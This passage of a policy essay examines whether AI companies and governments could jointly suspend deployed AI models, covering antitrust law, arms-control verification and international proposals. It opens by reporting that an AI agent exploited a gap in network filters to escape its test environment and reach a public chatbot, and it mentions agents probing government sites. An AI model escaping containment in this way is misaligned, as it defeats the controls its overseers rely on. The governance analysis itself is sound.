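OpenAI's second pause was broader. On September 20 an agent used a gap in the network filters around its test environment to reach a public chatbot. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and the public API kept running (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

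No rival is publicly known to have matched the September pause. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Two months later, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns, and nothing suggests that it was a response to OpenAI's pause.

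None of this is a fair test of Osgood's method, because OpenAI hardly used it. OpenAI announced each pause after it had begun and did not ask any named rival to do anything specific by any date. Outsiders could not see whether the training had stopped. For *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, the Russian business station BFM.ru interviewed experts who doubted that OpenAI would give time away to competitors and suspected it wanted publicity. A sceptic could add that a company short of computing power can use the machines it frees to serve customers, so it gives up less by pausing training than it seems to. Switching off a public service would have been much stronger evidence of intent, because anyone could have checked it and OpenAI would have lost sales.

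Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### The offer that a rival did match

One first move in 2026 got a quick response. At 10 a.m. on September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of other companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two and a half hours later, Sam Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work,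 and he made no commitment. OpenAI followed through about nine weeks later, when it began a pilot with METR and three other outside groups (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

This offer followed Osgood's rules more closely than either pause had. Anthropic made it publicly and without waiting for anyone, and it was specific and could be copied exactly by a rival. It also required little sacrifice, since letting evaluators in may be embarrassing but does not interrupt a service or delay a model. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. OpenAI had already brought in METR and another outside group after the Hugging Face attack, so it was extending a practice it had begun.

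Admitting evaluators also has different payoffs from pausing. If OpenAI stops training and Anthropic continues, Anthropic gains an advantage. If Anthropic admits evaluators and OpenAI refuses, OpenAI gains very little and looks as if it has something to hide. Refusing would have been awkward in September, with elections less than two months away and members of Congress demanding action on AI. OpenAI's quick agreement is therefore weak evidence that it would match a suspension. The offer may still matter later, because Amodei sees the evaluators as the way to verify any future promise to slow down, and a company is more likely to stop if it can check whether its rival has stopped.

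### What the first mover stands to lose

Critics reply that the first company to stop may lose its market position before anyone follows. *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an article on Tencent's technology news site 腾讯科技, describes a hypothetical company that delays a product by three months for safety checks while a competitor launches its next model a week later. Developers and business customers then move to the competitor, and investors lose confidence. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs, but that competitors could refuse.

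Osgood's answer was to keep the first step small and easy to reverse. The Soviet Union lost some months of testing between 1985 and 1987, then resumed. OpenAI did not visibly lose its competitive position after its August pause either. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it had temporarily stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. The pause may still set it back, since Altman had said that it would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A training pause, unlike suspending a deployed system, also gives customers no immediate reason to leave.

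A company could suspend a model in stages. One company, Alder, might announce on Monday that its own engineers will stop using its faulty model for three days from Thursday, and ask its rival, Birch, to do the same and to let a shared tester read both firms' logs. No customer would notice this first step. If Birch agreed, Alder could next switch off the feature that lets the model run code for a week, and after that suspend the whole model. If Birch ignored the first step, Alder's engineers would have lost three days' use of the model.

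This caution fits badly with the argument from responsibility. If Alder believes that strangers are using its model to attack hospitals, keeping its own engineers off the model for three days does not protect the hospitals, and Birch's failure to respond is no reason to resume normal use. Alder would have to shut down the whole service until it had fixed the problem, knowing that some customers would not return. Osgood's method is better suited to a danger that both firms share and that is distant enough for each to spend a few weeks finding out whether the other will respond.

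## The case that only governments can make joint suspension hold

A company that follows Osgood's method must publicly invite a competitor to withdraw a product. Such invitations can violate American competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with using a public call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. The FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted.

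Some people think only governments can make a joint suspension work because AI companies may have no lawful way to bind one another. Even a lawful promise between American companies would not bind anyone in China.

### Why a joint shutdown looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they supply is a standard example.

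Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this rule to a joint halt in AI development and concludes that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against one. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. That statement is only a prediction, and it concerns development rather than deployed systems, but it is closer to a promise to stop if rivals stop than anything in Anthropic's formal policy.

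Safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that follows a failed safety test, given how many people a dangerous AI system could hurt, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

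The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The voluntary version of coordinated pausing involves no agreement that a court could condemn, while a formal pact carries the most risk. Hiring a shared auditor carries a risk between the two, because each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still takes another's product off the market. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defecting make a pause effective and also prove that an agreement exists. The sample agreement between Alder and Birch would give a plaintiff very strong evidence, since it has a named rival, a fixed hour for stopping and a tester who reads both firms' logs.

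Felstead was writing about development. Suspending a deployed system would probably be riskier for the companies, because customers would lose something they had already paid for. Suppose Alder and Birch each have 5 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and both switch off for 30 days without refunds. The subscribers lose $200 million worth of service. Antitrust law triples damages, here to $600 million, and a court can make any one member of a conspiracy pay the whole sum, so Alder could have to compensate Birch's customers as well as its own. Refunds would reduce the damages, but businesses that had built products on either model could still claim their own losses.

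### What could make it lawful

Four legal routes could protect a joint suspension, and they differ mainly in who could still sue.

| Route | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A law or order requiring suspension | Companies obey the government, so they need no agreement with each other | Someone must define the danger in advance or decide quickly |
| A statutory exemption or defence | Covers private and federal suits, as far as its wording reaches | The wording may cover safety talks but not withdrawing a product |
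| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives a defence to federal and state antitrust claims, and to some contract claims | The president has to want it |
| A Justice Department business review letter | Makes a suit by the department unlikely | The FTC, the states and customers can still sue |

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop once a model passed a specified danger threshold, their compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. The executive branch may already have a less clean option. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter to one company, and it could send similar letters to every American company whose model had the same fault. That would be a joint suspension without any agreement among the companies. But those letters would rely on the same new reading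 of export law, and the June dispute ended before a court could rule on it.

Most of the bills so far cover less than a suspension would need. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. A summary from Schiff's office (2026) presents it partly as a response to Chinese campaigns to copy American models by collecting their answers. The act would give developers a defence in court if they worked together in good faith and only on a defined AI security risk. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) because it would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on such risks. The bill mainly covers threat assessments, testing and safeguards. Alder and Birch could use it to discuss their shared fault, but relying on it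 to switch off both products would be risky.

A House proposal, Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, comes closer. It would exempt companies that coordinate strategies to reduce AI security risks through delay or exchange information about those risks. To protect a suspension, an exemption would have to cover withdrawing a product from the market as well as delaying its release. Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. Any of these texts not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

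The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers companies legal protection without a new law. Under section 708, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors after finding a possible direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that act within the agreement then have a defence against antitrust suits. They may also have a defence against breach-of-contract claims over emergency actions, which would matter a great deal to a company that had cut off its paying customers.

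The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate the production and delivery of protective equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase the supply of a product, and using the same power to withdraw one would be new. But the act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so withdrawing a model that helped people attack power grids might qualify.

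A business review letter is easier to get. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department can change its mind later, and the letter doesn't stop customers from suing. Alder and Birch would have to get the letter long before they needed it, because once a fault is reported, their agreement gives them only until noon the next day to act.

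General guidance is also missing. In its last weeks, the Biden administration withdrew the antitrust agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, according to comments by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that wants new guidance to cover AI safety. The agencies are now rewriting the guidelines, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes.

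In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition. A third wanted regulation in advance instead of collaboration or an exemption, arguing that the big developers had shown they would not protect the public by themselves. The Chamber's question covered only new capabilities, so the experts who thought ordinary law could cope were not asked about shutting down a service with millions of subscribers.

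### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between AI companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes the request alongside Altman's reply that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The two men disagree less than it seems, because Altman can admit outside evaluators without any rival's cooperation, while Amodei also wants leading companies to agree to limit the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination of this kind is legally difficult. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies can already legally do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver implies.

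Amodei's waiver would not be enough for a joint suspension. It would allow companies to talk to each other but not to stop selling together, and customers could still sue even if federal officials promised not to.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to the complaint, the companies made an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly responded in favour. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. No ruling is publicly known.

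The claim looks weak on its facts. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by companies is not enough. Four executives publicly praised a proposal, which falls short of a contract. OpenAI's only specific promise that day was to admit evaluators, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, but no company had switched off a model as a result of the executives' statements.

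A real reciprocal suspension would fill both gaps for them, because there would be a signed text and every subscriber would know the hour the service stopped. The suit also rests on the theory that a public proposal and public replies can add up to an agreement. If a court accepted that, Osgood's method of moving first and inviting others to follow would be dangerous for any company whose rival responded.

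The Trump administration has shown little interest in helping. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some opponents of concentrated corporate power are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, although they propose a structure for safety talks.

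### The European rules

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. The European Union's main competition rule, Article 101 of its founding treaty, expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. Companies could once ask the European Commission to exempt a particular agreement, but Constantin reports that the EU abolished such exemptions in 2004. The Commission has since created only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers environmental and other sustainability goals.

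Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets four conditions: it must bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and preserve competition in a substantial part of the market. The last condition is the hardest for a joint suspension to meet, because if every leading developer switches off at once, little competition remains until they restart. Alder and Birch could meet it more easily if they suspended only the faulty models and other companies' models were still available, but those companies would then gain their customers. The Commission can give informal guidance in novel cases, but this would not bind the national courts where customers might sue.

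### What the international plans would do to running systems

Even if Washington and Brussels solved all this, an American statute could not switch off a service running on servers in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A one-sided suspension would leave less time than that, because customers who lost an American model could sign up for a Chinese one the same day, if it were good enough.

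The main international plans respond to the race to build better models. They ask much less of models that people already use.

| Plan | Whom it would bind | What it would slow or stop | Systems already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Automated AI development, once the tools to pace it exist | Not mentioned |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Companies, then democracies, then authoritarian states if possible | The rate of progress | Remain in service |
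| Amodei's legislation, November 2026 | Leading AI companies | Risky training, and the use of much stronger models to build their successors | Mostly remain in service |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 2025 | States, led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Current, safe applications remain available |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures by September. It asks only for help in developing the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, and does not specify who would have to slow down or when. Signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, commented that the idea works only if countries do it together and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another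 AI company, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Someone can therefore support international coordination and still think companies need not wait for it.

Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or letting users produce them. A requirement to test models before release would be harder to agree on, he thinks, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports this ranking and his comparison to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

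The easiest of the three agreements would affect running systems most. If a public model turned out to help users make a biological weapon, a country that had signed the ban would have to repair the model or take it down, however long it had been in service. The missile comparison fits a speed limit better than a suspension. A country that slows down keeps its best AI, just as a country that agrees to a cap keeps most of its missiles. But a country that suspends its best system loses the use of it for as long as the suspension lasts, so it has to care much more about whether the other side is cheating.

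Amodei turned to domestic law in November. He proposed legislation built on five principles:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test and audit them
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the government would have powers to pace development, including by blocking risky training

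He suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would delay a new internal use of a finished model, but the principle would not require the company to withdraw a model that its customers or engineers already relied on.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict companies far more. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if built with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP upwards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. The treaty would ban training another model on that scale, but people could presumably keep using DeepSeek-R1.

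To enforce the treaty, governments would first find existing AI chips, track new ones and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to those buildings. An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty. The treaty would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and countries that did not join could face sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project directly.

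This machinery could be adapted to suspension. Inspectors would already have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. To verify that a particular model was off, they would also have to identify which model was running, so they would need to look more closely at a company's or an army's computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for their plan, and propose building it in stages.

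### What governments have agreed so far

The US government's main response in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

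Unlike most of the international plans, the accord covers models in use. Under it, companies should monitor models during deployment as well as training and fix the problems they find. But a company can fix a problem while the model keeps running, and the accord has no provision for switching off a dangerous model, let alone for doing so when a competitor does. It creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done.

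The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a common trigger for suspensions. But the president's signature does not give the companies the antitrust defence that a Defense Production Act agreement would, so they will still need lawyers at the meetings. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become law.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on less. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could help with the first stage of a reciprocal suspension. If American engineers found a fault that probably affected Chinese models too, officials could warn Beijing before criminals did. But neither government would have to answer a call, or switch anything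 off after one. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### States break promises too

One objection is that governments cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and Russia's president admitted the violation only in 1992. Inspection helps, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

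States can also correct cheating without going to war. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that someone was again producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer and that governments had agreed to phase out. Researchers traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. But Beijing had little to lose by closing the private factories responsible, and it would have more to lose by switching off its own best AI system.

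A promise between states is thus no more self-enforcing than a promise between companies. But a government has power over domestic companies. It can compel Alder and Birch to open their logs, fine them if they restart early and protect them from their customers' lawsuits. A government can also punish foreign cheating in ways a company can't, for example by restricting trade or the sale of chips.

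Governments may also be harder to catch breaking a suspension than companies. A company that secretly restarts a model risks a fine from its regulator and a leak from its staff. If it restarts on its government's orders, the regulator is helping it, and an employee who talks may go to prison. An operator can also restore a suspended model in hours, whereas destroyed missiles take years to replace.

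Two governments could limit how much they had to trust each other by suspending models for short periods. Washington might order American companies to suspend the affected models for seven days and renew the order only if Beijing had done the same. Each side could check the other's public services from abroad, though neither could be sure what the other's army was running. Each would lose at most a week of service if the other did nothing.

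## The case against reciprocal suspension

Some opponents of a joint halt think it can't work, because nobody could prove that everyone had stopped. Others think it would do harm even if everyone complied. Nearly all of them are arguing against a long halt to AI development. Some of their objections are much weaker when applied to a short suspension of running systems, and a few are stronger.

### Five obstacles to a verified pause

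On June 4, 2026, Anthropic warned in an essay, "When AI Builds Itself", that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) discusses five obstacles to such a pause, four of which Anthropic had admitted.

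One objection is that verification takes time to establish. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but conceded that governments took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind such treaties. Alder and Birch's tester, however, could start checking the firms' public services on the day the firms signed.

Concealment is a harder problem. Developers can hide training runs far more easily than armies can hide missile silos, and the chips and electricity involved have many other uses. A developer that secretly continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". The objection is as strong against a suspension as against a training pause when a company or an army could secretly keep using a system internally.

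Verification of a pause would also have to cover every serious developer in the world, including any that might use the pause to get ahead. A suspension can be narrower, because it only needs to include operators whose models share the fault.

Goldstein also thinks nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of AI chips, whose total computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. TSMC of Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing, which is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a treaty because inspectors would know where to start counting. The supply chain hardly matters for a one-week suspension, because chips that leave the factory next month can't help anyone cheat this week.

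Anthropic left out one obstacle, China. Goldstein doubts that Beijing would join a pause, and thinks it is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to blunt the American lead. There is a little evidence on the other side. In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports Trump, treats the remark as a major step, but Trump described only a conversation about a possibility. Even without China, American companies could still suspend models that share a fault.

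Goldstein doesn't want Anthropic to give up. He thinks the danger may make the attempt imperative even against steep odds.

### When proof of compliance helps an enemy

A deeper objection comes from the study of arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states keep building weapons, even when an agreement to stop would save both sides money, because inspectors who can see everything learn much more than whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, according to the paper, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

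Their mathematical model has two thresholds for the chance that inspectors catch a violation. The chance must be high enough to deter cheating, and this minimum rises if a cheater could arm quickly or would gain a lot. But a higher chance of detection requires more access, and more access teaches inspectors more that would help their own country win a war. Above some maximum, their country would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, no level of inspection would work if deterring cheating took a 70% chance of detection but any access that gave more than 50% left the inspected state too vulnerable. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

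The same problem could arise with data centres. Suppose Washington and Beijing each suspend their best model for a week, and the United States proves it by letting Chinese inspectors measure the electricity use of its 40 largest data centres. Five of them stop drawing power. The inspectors now have good evidence that the model is off, but they also know which five buildings ran it and roughly how much computing power it needs. If the US Navy was using the model to plan operations, Chinese commanders know which buildings to strike in a war, and that the Navy is without its model this week. The inspectors will also have questions about the 35 buildings still drawing power, which American officials could answer only by revealing what those computers do.

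Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Likewise, a government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might still be keeping its promise to suspend its AI systems.

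Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The suspension of a public AI service would be as easy to check as the battleships were, since anyone abroad can see whether the service is running, but it would be harder to check whether a model is still running inside an army or a developer's own offices.

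In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that states almost never managed to limit those that were both hard to tell from their civilian versions and widely used across the armed forces and the economy. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They base this forecast on other technologies because they had no AI treaties to study. They suggest that states try to limit one another's behaviour instead of their capabilities, although the victim of a violation can then respond only after the damage is done. Suspending public AI services fits that advice fairly well, because outsiders can observe the suspension and each side keeps its model.

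The best reply comes from the history of the INF Treaty. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The AI equivalent would be a device that showed only whether a particular model was running. A trusted third party could do the same job, though after what the CIA did in Iraq, a government might not trust one.

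The trade-off is also milder between companies, because a tester who leaked Alder's logs would expose the company's customers and trade secrets but wouldn't help anyone plan a missile strike. If states agreed to a short suspension, one that cheated would gain only a week's use of its system, which lowers the level of monitoring needed under the model. But it could restart the system within hours, which raises that level.

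### What users and patients would lose

The simplest argument against a joint halt is that AI does a lot of good. Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and came to think AI would be the most effective way to find them. If a one-year halt to AI development delayed a treatment by a year, and that treatment would save 50,000 lives annually, the halt would result in 50,000 deaths that the treatment could have prevented.

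A week's suspension would delay such a treatment by a week at most, but it would also take away something people already use. A hospital that relies on Alder's model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations would have to find a substitute by noon. Defenders against cyberattacks would also lose their tools. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of the Firefox browser used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Suspending such a model because criminals could misuse it would also interrupt similar repairs.

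Supporters of a long halt can argue that it would spare current users, but supporters of suspension can't. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave current, safe applications running, while a suspension switches one off. A joint suspension is harder on users than a unilateral one because it also removes their obvious alternative. When Fable 5 went offline in June, its users could turn to OpenAI's models. If Alder and Birch suspend together, neither firm's customers can turn to the other. Their loss would be more concrete than that of the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September.

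The best reply is to keep the suspension narrow, so that both firms' older models stay available, and to weigh the harm to users against the harm to people being attacked. Alder's customers benefit from the model, but the people attackers are using it against may never have agreed to that risk. If the older models do most jobs adequately, a week without the newest one may do users little harm. This reply is much weaker for users who depend on something only the newest model can do.

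### Losing the American lead

Anthropic itself made a detailed case for protecting the American lead in the paper that describes the Firefox repairs, published three weeks before its essay on pausing. It estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It thought the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed loopholes in chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. It feared that in a neck-and-neck race companies would skip safety precautions and governments would be reluctant to regulate. It also expected safety talks with China to go best when the United States was far ahead.

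A six-month halt that China ignored could therefore use up the whole lead. Even a halt that China joined might freeze the lead at a few months when it could have grown to two years. Anthropic doesn't discuss suspending deployed systems in the paper, but two of the areas of competition it names, adoption at home and distribution abroad, depend on them. A Brazilian bank that lost access to its American model for a month might switch to a cheaper Chinese one and keep using it.

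A reciprocal suspension would avoid much of this problem, because the Chinese service would have to stop too. The loss from a short suspension is also small. If American engineers worked twice as fast with the suspended model, losing it for 30 days would set them back 15 days, compared with a lead of several months. Chinese engineers who had lost their own model would also fall behind, and Chinese companies that copy American models would have to wait until the service returned.

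Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states. He also values being ahead because he thinks it lets Anthropic lead the industry towards safer practices by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. But if every company suspended together, Anthropic would keep roughly the same position relative to the others, and its example would arguably be stronger if it had switched off a profitable model.

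The White House also objected to slowing down. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters on September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes this remark and a post from the next day, in which Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He added that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks significant safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely until something goes badly wrong.

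Yet this administration, which opposes slowing the American industry as a whole, forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June because it considered them dangerous. It might therefore support a narrow suspension more readily than a pause in development.

The former Trump official David Sacks objected to the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, saying that limiting access to advanced American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes his warning that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Unlike most objections to a slowdown, this one applies directly to models already in use. But Sacks was criticising restrictions that applied only to American companies, and a reciprocal suspension would also restrict their rivals.

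### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Sacks also thinks the companies asking for a slowdown want to protect themselves. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", or an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), he had argued in June that Anthropic was using talk of danger to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Vice President JD Vance shared this suspicion, telling reporters in September that it felt like "a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them.

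Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge from a very different position. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race. He is particularly doubtful about the outside evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He argues that supervisors inside banks can do their job because the government requires the banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

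Karpf objects to who decides, and his remedy is tougher government enforcement. Sacks would reject that remedy, but supporters of a coordinated slowdown can largely accept it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at the same time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of the July letter, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself.

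The charge of self-protection applies less to suspension than to rules about development. A large company can afford years of compulsory testing before launching a model more easily than a small one can. But a company that suspends a leading model loses sales, and a small competitor whose model is still running can pick up the customers. Anthropic didn't act as if suspension would help it in June, when it refused to withdraw its model until the government ordered it to.

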